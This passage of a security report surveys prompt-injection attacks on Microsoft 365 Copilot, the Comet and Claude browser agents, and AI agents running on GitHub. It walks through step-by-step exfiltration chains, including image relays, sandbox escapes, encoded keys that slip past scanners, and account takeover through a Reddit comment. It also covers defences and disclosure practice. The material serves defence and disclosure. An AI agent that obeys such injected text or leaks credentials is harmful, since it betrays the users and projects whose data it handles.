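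The employee sees Copilot "thinking" for a moment. Programmers have long known the last two weaknesses from ordinary websites. Step 3 relies on a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Step 4 uses server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a trusted server to make a request for them. Microsoft could fix both flaws without solving prompt injection.

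Press reports disagree about how serious SearchLeak was. TechRadar gave it 10 out of 10. Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, in the CVE record reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026). STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) lists 7.5. The scores of 6.5 and 7.5 come from the same formula and differ only in whether the victim has to do something. SearchLeak needs a click, so 6.5 is the better figure. STAR Labs also shows that Microsoft rated the flaw "critical" on its own separate scale, which may partly explain the confusion. Microsoft published the record on 4 June 2026 and had fixed the flaw by early that month.

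### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team behind EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, presented three new attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each begins like EchoLeak, with an email that nobody has to open. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot would not follow blunt commands, but it could still mistake instructions for a legitimate request. EchoLeak had passed the classifier the same way about 18 months earlier.

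In the image attack (CVE-2026-124115), Copilot puts the data in an image URL, and Bing relays it to the attacker. SearchLeak had used a similar channel but needed at least one click, according to Antipov (2026) in the Russian news report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*.

The file attack (CVE-2026-124132) sends out the stolen data without using the browser, so a list of servers that the browser may contact doesn't block it. Copilot creates a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document with a link that contains the stolen data, and saves the document to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services. Microsoft's servers then process the new file in the background and follow the link. In Cato's tests, the data arrived one to eight minutes after the chat ended, even when nobody opened the document.

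The code attack (CVE-2026-78501) is the most direct. Copilot can run Python programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, allows no network traffic in or out. Cato got around this isolation and had a program in the sandbox send data straight to an outside server. Earlier in the year, Check Point had also gotten data out of ChatGPT's supposedly isolated container, but through DNS lookups. Antipov says the flaw's severity score was raised from 7.4 to 8.6. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's tools can use the same code feature, but Cato has not confirmed that they had the flaw.

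Cato's researchers directed AI agents to help find these attacks. The agents wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. This makes variants easier to find, and a criminal who pays for Copilot could use the same method.

Cato's researchers developed three attacks on Microsoft Copilot, reported them to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, and published after Microsoft had fixed all three. They knew of no use against real victims. The full headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) wrongly describes a "campaign" to steal data from victims.

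### What recurs

| Case | Product | Entry path | Exit channel | Reported | Fixed | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Picture request relayed by Teams | January 2025 | May 2025 | None |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Link that pre-fills a prompt | Repeated exchanges with the attacker's server | August 2025 | January 2026 | None reported |
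| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Link that pre-fills a prompt; web page that alters memory | Request to an outside server | December 2025 | By 18 August 2026 | None reported |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Link that pre-fills a prompt | Picture request relayed by Bing | CVE number reserved 30 April 2026 | Early June 2026 | None |
| ReLeak, code | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Direct request from the code sandbox | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | None |
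| ReLeak, files | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Link in a saved file, fetched by Microsoft's servers | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | None |
| ReLeak, images | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Picture request relayed by Bing | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | None |

SearchLeak is a true variant of EchoLeak. Both attack the same product and hide data in an image URL that a permitted Microsoft service fetches. SearchLeak uses Bing instead of Teams, and a timing flaw instead of the overlooked link format. ReLeak's image attack is a variant of both, combining EchoLeak's entry path with SearchLeak's relay.

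ReLeak's file attack is less clear-cut. A Microsoft server again fetches an address for the attacker, but it finds the address in a file, where neither the link filter nor the browser's list applies. In January 2025, while searching for an exit channel for EchoLeak, Aim Labs had already looked into getting SharePoint's servers to fetch an address. The code attack relies on a new flaw in the same product. It shares only its entry path with EchoLeak, and no fix to pictures or links would have prevented it.

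Microsoft's record on attacks by link is mixed. SearchLeak used the same entry path as Reprompt in a different product, so it did not bypass the Reprompt fix. It does suggest that Microsoft had not applied what it learned from Copilot Personal to its product for companies. CoSnitch, like Reprompt, affected Copilot Personal. Varonis reported it before the Reprompt fix, so it cannot have been designed to get around that fix, but Copilot Personal may have remained open to an attack by link for another seven months.

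The link and the relay that recur in these leaks are both useful features, but Microsoft could restrict them further. Copilot could display the prompt from a link and wait for the user to send it, although some users would send it unread. A permitted service could refuse to fetch addresses that come from Copilot's answers, which would stop relays through that service without having to detect the injection.

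Which layer failed depended on the attack:

- **EchoLeak:** the classifier missed the email, the link filter missed a format, and the permitted list included a relay.
- **Reprompt and CoSnitch:** Copilot ran a prompt from a link without asking the user. In CoSnitch's second technique, it also let a web page write to its memory.
- **SearchLeak:** Copilot again ran a prompt from a link, the clean-up step came too late, and the permitted list included another relay.
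- **ReLeak:** the classifier missed all three attacks. The deterministic protections then failed in three ways, through the Bing relay, the background processing of files and the sandbox.

There were other disclosures besides these five. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes further leaks from both Copilot products, which Rehberger reported in 2025 and Microsoft fixed under CVE-2026-24299. One of them sent data out through a preview of web code. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) covers another leak, CVE-2026-26129, from May 2026.

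### Cato's criticism and Microsoft's position

A year after EchoLeak, Cato says "too little progress has been made" (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). It argues that Copilot still can't reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions. Cato sells security products for AI, so it has a commercial interest in making this claim, but its three working attacks support it.

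In its advisory on ReLeak, Microsoft tells customers that they need to do nothing because the fixes are server-side. Microsoft never promised in its 2025 account of its defences that the classifier would catch everything. By that standard, some emails can be expected to manipulate the model, and the other layers should keep the data from leaving. ReLeak is therefore more damaging to Microsoft's position than a missed email alone would be, because it also got past protections that were supposed to work every time.

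Microsoft's speed is somewhat more encouraging, though the five cases show no steady improvement. Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw between 28 and 50 days after Cato's report, compared with about four months for EchoLeak. The other two ReLeak fixes took between 83 and 109 days. CoSnitch took the longest, at about eight months.

The Bing relay is the clearest support for Cato's criticism. SearchLeak was public by 16 June 2026, when Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) described it, and Microsoft had already fixed it. But Cato could still send data out through Bing that summer, and Microsoft did not close this route until 15 November. Either the June fix had left the relay in place or Cato had found another way to use it. For five months, some form of the relay still worked while criminals could read about it. To use it against Copilot, they would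 also have needed an email that got past the classifier and a picture that survived Copilot's clean-up.

*EchoLeak* proposed a broader change in 2025, under which Copilot would never place an outside sender's email in the same input as a company's internal documents. An instruction injected through the email could then not leak those documents through either known or new exit channels. However, Copilot would also be unable to compare a supplier's emailed offer with the company's own budget.

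## Browser agents and laboratory tests: whether defences survive new attacks

A browser agent clicks and types in the user's own browser, on sites where the user is already logged in. An attacker who controls the agent can send stolen data out through almost any of those sites, which makes the agent harder to protect than a chat window. In July 2025, researchers at the browser maker Brave found that Comet, a rival browser from the AI search company Perplexity, obeyed instructions hidden in web pages.

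### Comet and the failed retest

Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, show how one comment on the discussion site Reddit could take over a reader's Perplexity account. The attacker hid the payload behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until someone clicks on it. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, Comet sent part of it to the model without separating it from the user's request. The model then carried out the comment's instructions:

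1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there.
2. It went to a Perplexity login page and requested a one-time password for that address. The page's web address had an extra dot at the end, so the browser treated it as a different site, on which the user was not yet logged in.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was logged in, and read the password.
4. It posted the email address and the password as a reply to the attacker's comment.

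Browsers normally stop code on one site from reading data on another. That protection did not help here, because the agent moved between sites as the user would. OpenAI's later rule about web addresses would not have stopped the last step either, because the agent typed the data into a reply box.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July and Perplexity released a fix two days later. That was much faster than OpenAI or Microsoft had been with ChatGPT and Copilot, but Brave tested the fix the next day and found it incomplete. By 13 August the attack seemed to have stopped working, and on 20 August Brave published an account of how it worked. Later tests showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again, with the method now public.

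Brave does not explain what Perplexity changed or how the later tests differed from the one on 13 August. A fix could pass one test and fail the next if it blocked only a detail of the original attack, such as the spoiler tags, a phrase in the payload or the address with the extra dot. If the original comment no longer works, the vendor may have solved the problem or may only have blocked one of these details. To find out which, a tester has to change one part of the attack at a time, for instance by moving the payload out of the spoiler tag or asking for the same theft in different words.

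PPC Land reports that several organisations disclosed critical vulnerabilities in Comet between August and October 2025. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that Brave's later disclosures showed the problem was industry-wide. Brave had a commercial interest in the subject because it was building a competing assistant, but its attack worked.

Brave also recommended that such browsers treat page content as untrusted, check each action the model proposes against what the user asked for, get the user's approval before sensitive steps such as sending an email, and keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing. Summarising a Reddit page doesn't require access to Gmail, and if Comet had been unable to open other sites while doing so, the attack would have failed however the attacker worded the comment. Sahib writes that OpenAI adopted several of the recommendations in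 its Atlas browser.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

Vendors also run the cycle of attack and repair in-house. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to attack the agent in Atlas. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, gets a reward if it succeeds, and gradually does more of what worked. One attempt goes as follows:

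1. The attacker model drafts an injection, such as an email to plant in a user's inbox.
2. A simulator runs the Atlas agent on a task in which it comes across that email, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker model studies the record, revises the email and runs the simulation again, several times if necessary.
4. It commits to a final version, and the result becomes part of its training.

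The full record gives OpenAI an advantage over outsiders. Radware's researchers had improved ShadowLeak by studying the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed, but OpenAI does not show users all of it. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent finds a planted email in the inbox and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead.

According to OpenAI, the attacker model can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. A month earlier Anthropic, which like OpenAI uses both human and automated testing, had written that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks.

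OpenAI trains new versions of the agent to ignore attacks that currently succeed. It had released one such version to all Atlas users by 22 December 2025, after its attacker model found a new class of attacks. The attack records also reveal weaknesses outside the model, for example in monitoring or in the safety instructions that OpenAI adds to the model's input. OpenAI can also have the attacker model imitate techniques it sees criminals using.

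This process can close a flaw before any outsider knows of it. But Atlas was already in use, so its users were exposed to the new class of attacks until the update. OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped. The agent also learns mainly from the attacks one attacker model finds, and someone who searches differently may find others. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams, calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and aims to make attacks more difficult and costly.

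### Anthropic's success rates

Anthropic has published figures for its browser agent, the Claude in Chrome extension (originally Claude for Chrome), since the pilot in August 2025. The tests changed over that period, so the rows below do not form a single trend.

| Published | Version tested | Attacks | Success without added safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot | 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
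| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Professional red-teamers, 129 scenarios | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Professional red-teamers, 129 scenarios | 29.7% | 0% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Professional red-teamers, 129 scenarios | 3.7% | 0% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of November 2025 | Professional red-teamers | 17.6% | 16.7% |

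Willison (2025) called the pilot's 11.2 per cent "still a catastrophic failure rate". By November the figure was 1.4 per cent, which Anthropic said was still a meaningful risk.

The last row shows why. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that the company retired its first test once no attack succeeded against its newest models, and replaced it with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, people paid to attack a product to test it. Anthropic then ran the old Opus 4.5 on the new attacks. The test settings had also changed, so the rise from 1.4 to 16.7 per cent is not all due to the attacks. It is fairer to compare the safeguards' effect within each test. In November they stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and on the new attacks they stopped about one in twenty.

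The newer safeguards did far better on the same kind of attack. Anthropic's probes scan what the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and warn the model about suspicious text. A separate classifier checks each action before the model takes it and blocks any that do not match the user's request, much as Brave had proposed. An attack has to get past both. In the July test, almost 30 per cent of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded without these safeguards, and none succeeded with them. In August Anthropic found successful attacks on only one of its newer models, Claude Fable 5, where 0.3 per cent of attempts succeeded, all in low-severity scenarios.

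The zeros do not prove immunity. Zero successes in 129 scenarios are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent in similar scenarios. Anthropic also says in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 that the attacks in its browser test came from testing Claude Opus 4.7 and were then applied to newer models. If this is also true of the July figures, they measure how well attacks on an older model carry over to other models. That might explain why Opus 4.8, the next version after 4.7, did worse than the older Opus 4.5.

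Another test in the September card shows how much the success rate depends on which attacks are used. Gray Swan's benchmark covers coding, tool use and control of a computer's screen. After Gray Swan added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks, the success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0 per cent in July to 4.8 per cent in September. The setup had also changed, with some requests now going to Opus 4.8 instead, but Anthropic found that this made little difference for the two other models it checked. On the expanded benchmark, the rate against Fable 5.1 was 1.0 per cent.

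Results depend on the setting as much as on the attacks. For its Claude Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic had Gray Swan run a one-week bug bounty in which experts attacked models without knowing which was which. The attack success rate was 0.19 per cent against Opus 4.8 and 3.08 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But the bounty had no browser scenarios, and Opus 4.8 failed in 31.5 per cent of browser attempts.

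Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5, released that September, is better than its predecessor at resisting injections in web pages and tools but worse at resisting those in text that users paste in. Samoilenko's 2023 attack on ChatGPT used pasted text. Anthropic says its probes scan the results of the model's tools, but pasted text arrives in the user's message.

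An attack that Manifold Security published in July 2026 would not have counted in any of these tests. Constantin reports that Claude's extension waits for a click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that a person had clicked. Another extension in the same browser could forge the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high-severity, and critical if the user had switched on the "Act without asking" setting, because Claude then read the data silently.

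The attacker first has to get a malicious extension onto the victim's computer, which is harder than sending an email. But training the model to resist injections would not help, because the attack doesn't use hidden text to deceive the model. The action classifier might not help either, since a forged click looks like a request from the user. Claude in Chrome's code instead needs an ordinary check that the click is real. Such checks became more important in August, when Anthropic let Claude in Chrome approve its own actions by default, subject to the classifier.

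### Attacks adjusted to the defence

An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat the particular defence under test. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' attempts to get forbidden answers). The researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences added warnings to the prompt, some retrained the model, and others filtered its input or planted a secret that an injection would disturb. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

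In the researchers' automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed a batch of attacks, scored them against the defended system, kept the best and revised them. Some versions used the model's internal calculations to choose the revisions, some used reinforcement learning, and some had another language model rewrite the text. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. In a separate part of the study, more than 500 people competed for prize money and together broke every defence they were given. The papers that introduced the defences had mostly tested them against fixed sets of older attacks. Anthropic cites the study when it warns that such sets can create "a false sense of security".

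Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, followed one adaptive attacker for much longer. They put three secrets in the instructions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and had a second copy of the model try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round, for up to 500 rounds, and built on whichever had come closest to succeeding. This is direct injection by the chatbot's own user, so the test conditions differ from those a browser agent faces when it reads a web page.

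| Defence | Rounds until the attacker got the secrets |
|---|---|
| Filters on incoming messages | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and the end | 277 |

After 25 rounds, the attacker had not fully broken any of these defences, but all had begun to leak, with scores from 0.05 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is full disclosure. In the longer runs, scores stayed low for many rounds, then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round. A vendor who stopped testing after 250 messages would have seen signs of weakness but would not have learned that all of them would fail.

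Deep and colleagues conclude that only a filter on the chatbot's output held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But that result was almost guaranteed, because the filter blocked any answer that contained text from the secret instructions, and the researchers counted a leak only when an answer contained much the same text. If an attacker had got the model to spell a password backwards, the filter would have let it through and the researchers would not have counted it as a leak. Several of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences. The more interesting result is that the other defences, used together without the filter, let out only fragments and no secrets in 5,000 attacks.

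Attacks succeed less often against the best products of 2026 than the 90 per cent rates of 2025 would suggest. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a coding test with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had been trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models. With probes switched on, 0.18 per cent of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but with 200 attempts per scenario it succeeded at least once in four of the 40. The second figure is more relevant for a criminal who needs only one success and can keep trying unnoticed. Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom know the exact setup and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

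### Rules that do not depend on the model

Some defences restrict what can happen if an injection fools the model. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, present in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It separates control (which steps the agent takes) from data (the content those steps handle).

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to find the delivery date in a supplier's latest email and put it in her calendar. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

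1. A first model sees only Maria's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts a date from it and creates a calendar entry.
2. A second model reads the email and returns the date. It has no tools, so it cannot send or open anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a label on every value, recording where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against rules written in advance. If an action would send private data to someone not allowed to see it, the software blocks it or asks Maria.

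A hidden instruction in the email to look up the office door code does not affect the plan, because the model that planned the steps never read the email. Even if the second model follows the instruction, it can only return a value for the date. The design guarantees that untrusted text cannot add steps to the program and that data cannot go where the rules forbid, however an attack is worded, including in ways nobody has thought of yet.

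The guarantee does not stop the email from supplying a false date or distorting a summary Maria asks for. Someone also has to write the rules, and if approval prompts appear too often, Maria may start approving without reading. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. The drop in completed tasks could well be larger for a browser agent, which often has to see a page before it can decide what to click. The design does not work at all for a request such as "do what this email asks", because the steps are in the untrusted text.

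Rules in ordinary software also have to be written correctly, which is difficult. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) studied software flaws that an attacker can exploit only through a language model. In about half of them, a program runs code or evaluates expressions the model has written, so an attacker who can influence the model can run their own code. A developer can fix this by limiting what the program will run, without changing the model.

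Ma and colleagues found 41 flaws of this kind in 2,888 vulnerability records for open-source AI software. They then tried to repair them with five AI repair agents, each running four models. To test each patch, the researchers wrote variants that exploited the same root cause in other ways, and checked that the patch stopped these as well as the known exploit and that the software still worked. On average, the share of flaws repaired at the first attempt was 10.8 per cent lower than for conventional flaws. Of the 20 combinations of agent and model, 16 repaired nothing in at least one category. An average of 72.3 per cent of patches were either secure or functional, but not both.

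The study measures AI repair agents, so it doesn't show how often vendors' own patches fail. The researchers kept only variants that the developers' real fix blocked, so the tests could not expose any the developers had missed. But Comet needed this method in July 2025, and a vendor could apply it before releasing a fix.

### When a fix generalises

Blocking a payload's wording protects against little beyond that wording. Deep and colleagues' attacker found that one chatbot refused requests that mentioned its "system prompt" but answered when asked about its "prompt instructions". Finding this took another attempt but no special knowledge.

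Anthropic's models never saw the 129 browser scenarios in training, yet the attack success rate without added safeguards fell from 31.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 3.7 per cent for Opus 5. Training must therefore have taught the newer model something more general than a list of known attacks. It is uncertain how much more general, because every new set of attacks can raise the rate again, as happened with Opus 5 in September. The same doubt applies to separate classifiers like Anthropic's, which are also trained models, although an attacker has to defeat them and the main model at once.

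A rule enforced outside the model applies however an attack is worded, but only to the actions and routes that its programmers included. Copilot's list of permitted servers did not stop leaks through Teams and Bing. CaMeL covers more because it tracks the data itself rather than relying on a list of destinations, but it makes the agent somewhat less useful. Each kind of fix therefore needs a different retest. Rewording the attack is enough to expose a weak filter, while a trained model needs to be tested by new attackers with time to adapt. Rewording does not help against an outside rule, so the tester should look for an action or exit channel that the rule leaves out.

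## AI agents on GitHub: bounties paid without public warnings

ChatGPT and Copilot run on their vendors' machines, so one fix there protects every user. Software projects also run AI agents on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, but each project chooses its agent's version and settings. On a public project, strangers can usually open an issue (a bug report or request) or send a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Popular projects get more of these than their maintainers can read, and many now have an AI agent sort the issues or review the changes.

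The agent often runs through GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. The project stores a file of instructions called a workflow. When someone opens an issue, GitHub starts a temporary machine, called the runner, to carry out the workflow. The runner may hold several secret keys. The project uses one to pay for the AI model. Another, the GitHub token, lets the agent write to the project, and others may give access to cloud accounts or allow it to publish new releases.

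This is another example of Willison's lethal trifecta, and the attacker doesn't need a server, because opening an issue can start the agent and the stolen key can come back as a comment on the same page. Microsoft (2026) points out that the workflow file is also public, so an attacker can read how the project has set up its agent before attacking.

### PromptPwnd

The security company Aikido named the general mistake PromptPwnd in early December 2025, and Underhill (2025) covered it on 4 December in *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions*. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes the mistake as a workflow that pastes a stranger's text into the model's prompt and gives the model tools that can run commands or edit issues, with powerful keys accessible.

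Aikido's main example was Google's project for Gemini CLI, a coding agent. Gemini sorted the project's incoming issues on a runner that held a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token. Google had limited the agent to four commands, one for printing text and three for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. A planted issue could still make the model use the edit command to put the keys in the issue's text. Aikido tried this on a private copy with test keys. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

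Google had already taken a standard precaution by passing the issue's text to the workflow in a form that the runner could not execute as a command. This prevents ordinary command injection, much as a parameterised query prevents SQL injection, but the model still reads the text.

Anthropic's Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex were safer by default. They run only when someone with write access to the project triggers them, unless the owner turns this check off. An attack on Codex also requires a second unsafe setting. Daelman found that with the check off, an attacker could almost always get a GitHub token out of Claude Code Action.

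Aikido reported that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected. It did not say how many projects were affected, and it had confirmed a working attack in only some of the workflows. CyberScoop reports that Aikido withheld some of its evidence while other companies made repairs. Aikido sells scanners for this kind of mistake, but it also released its detection rules for anyone to use. No vendor could patch all these workflows, because each project had written its own. An attacker later published a compromised release of the coding assistant Cline, which had an agent of this kind that read issues.

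### Comment and Control

Aonan Guan, a security engineer, reported the same kind of flaw to Anthropic in October 2025, before Aikido published. His report was still private when Aikido published, so Aikido seems to have found the flaw independently. Guan then tested other agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. His post of 15 April 2026, which ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces, describes attacks on three of them.

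| Agent | What it read | What it leaked | Where the leak appeared | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a pull request | Anthropic key and GitHub token | Comment on the pull request; log of the run | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Title, text and comments of an issue | Gemini key | Comment on the issue | $1,337 |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Hidden text in an issue | Four credentials, including a GitHub token | File in a new pull request | $500 |

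Claude Code Security Review checks proposed code for security flaws. It copied the title of each pull request into the prompt, and Claude ran with no limit on its tools and with access to the runner's keys. Guan wrote a title that made Claude list the running programs and their settings, which included the keys. Claude then posted the list as a security finding. The keys also appeared in the log, which an attacker can check but few maintainers read. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that come from an outsider's copy of a project, so only projects that had relaxed this rule were vulnerable.

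To attack Gemini, the researchers added a passage to a GitHub issue and made it look like a section of trusted content. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, the passage overrode the model's safety instructions, and Gemini published its own key.

Copilot Agent writes code for issues that a maintainer assigns to it. Guan hid the payload in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display, so the maintainer saw only a harmless request. GitHub had also added three protections that don't depend on the model, and Guan got past all of them:

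- A filter removed the keys from the settings of any command that the agent ran. But other programs on the runner still had the keys, and a command could read those programs' settings.
- A scanner checked the agent's work for keys before publication. It looked for their usual opening characters, so it missed keys that the agent had encoded.
- A firewall allowed connections only to approved sites. GitHub itself was one of them, because the agent has to deliver its code there.

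The firewall failed in much the same way as Microsoft 365 Copilot's list of permitted servers.

### How the vendors responded

Anthropic asked Guan whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens. He confirmed that it could, and in November the company raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100. It explained that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It blocked the one command Guan had used to list programs and added security advice to its documentation.

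Guan told SecurityWeek that Google put extra warnings in the model's instructions but left its tools unchanged (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). Google paid $1,337, according to Guan's post, though The Next Web described the payment as undisclosed.

GitHub first closed the report, calling the problem a known issue that it couldn't reproduce and that posed no significant risk. Guan replied with parts of Copilot's code, which showed that GitHub had built the filter to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It still called the exposure a known architectural limitation and said it was exploring ways to restrict it further.

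When Guan published, none of the three had assigned a CVE or issued a public advisory. The Next Web suggests that this is partly because the industry has no established way to disclose flaws that arise from a model's behaviour. That is a weak excuse in Anthropic's case, because the company had fixed its flaw by changing ordinary code, and a CVE could have told users which versions lacked the change.

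Guan had not attempted a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, but he warned that an attacker could get the same information by reading system files. Two weeks after his post, Microsoft reported such a leak in Claude Code Action, Anthropic's more general agent for GitHub. Anthropic had isolated the commands that this agent runs and removed the keys from their settings. But the agent's file-reading tool ran outside that isolation and could open a system file that contained the keys. Microsoft's payload presented the task as a compliance review and had Claude alter the key before printing it, so that GitHub's scanner would not recognise it. Anthropic blocked access to such files on 5 May, six days after the report.

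In August, eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reported new attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in which a single malicious GitHub issue could lead to stolen keys. All three vendors released mitigations, and Anthropic assigned CVE-2026-54316 to a flaw in its coding agent. Anthropic has also hired a head of vulnerability disclosure.

Anthropic has been inconsistent about public warnings, though. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* covers two other flaws in the barrier that limits which sites Claude Code can contact, only one of which had a CVE. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, Anthropic said it had already fixed the flaw without a CVE when the report arrived. It had published the fix in its public code on 27 March 2026 and released it four days later, without mentioning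 it in the release notes.

### Why silence matters more here

OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak protected every user even though the company didn't tell the researchers about it, but a silent fix to a GitHub agent protects only the projects that install it. Many projects pin the components of their workflows, which means the workflow uses one exact version of each component until someone edits the file. Pinning is sensible because it stops a hijacked update from being installed automatically, but it also blocks automatic fixes.

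Without a CVE, security scanners can't flag the old version, and without an advisory, nobody tells the owner to update. The patch gap can then last for as long as the project uses the agent. (Copilot Agent is less of a concern, since GitHub operates it and can change it for everyone.)

Owners also have to do some things that an update can't. Installing the fix doesn't make a leaked key secret again, so owners have to check old logs and comments for leaks and replace any exposed keys. Many workflows also need new settings. Microsoft recommends never letting one agent read strangers' text, access secrets and take outside actions all at once. Guan recommends giving an agent only the tools its job requires. Anthropic's documentation had some security advice, but a maintainer who had set up the agent months earlier had little reason to read it again.

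### Whether a warning helps attackers more

An advisory also tells criminals that a flaw exists and roughly where to look. Projects that update at once benefit, but the rest are in more danger than before. AI strengthens this objection because a criminal may need very little information to find an exploit. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. He could have used it well before the public patch.

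Keeping quiet about a fix protects users only if criminals can't find it by other means. Anthropic made both of its silent fixes in public code, where anyone could compare the old and new versions. Research in 2026 shows that AI models can do a lot with such a comparison.

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. For each fix, a model received the changed code, a severity rating and copies of the program from before and after the fix, but no advisory. Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, crashed the old version for 14 of the fixes and built a working exploit for eight. It finished the first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had made these fixes public a median of 19 days before users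 received them.

The researchers also repeated the test on 21 fixes to the core of Windows, this time with Microsoft's short advisories but no source code. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Claude Opus 4.8, a publicly available model tested with its safeguards off, built two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows.

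By October, attackers could download a model able to do similar work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, a model the company Z.ai had released in August, a version of Firefox and the information public on the day of that version's release. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) adds that the model had only a few simple tools and one initial instruction, to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. It had to recognise the security fixes itself, and its goal was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker.

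GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preparation. For the most recent versions, the model also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Similar attempts on Chrome cost roughly another $100,000 and failed.

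Mozilla had described its Firefox security fixes as ordinary improvements, but the model identified them anyway. An attacker with such a model could probably also find a fix that a vendor such as Anthropic made to a GitHub agent without announcing it, while users who had pinned older versions would still not know about it.

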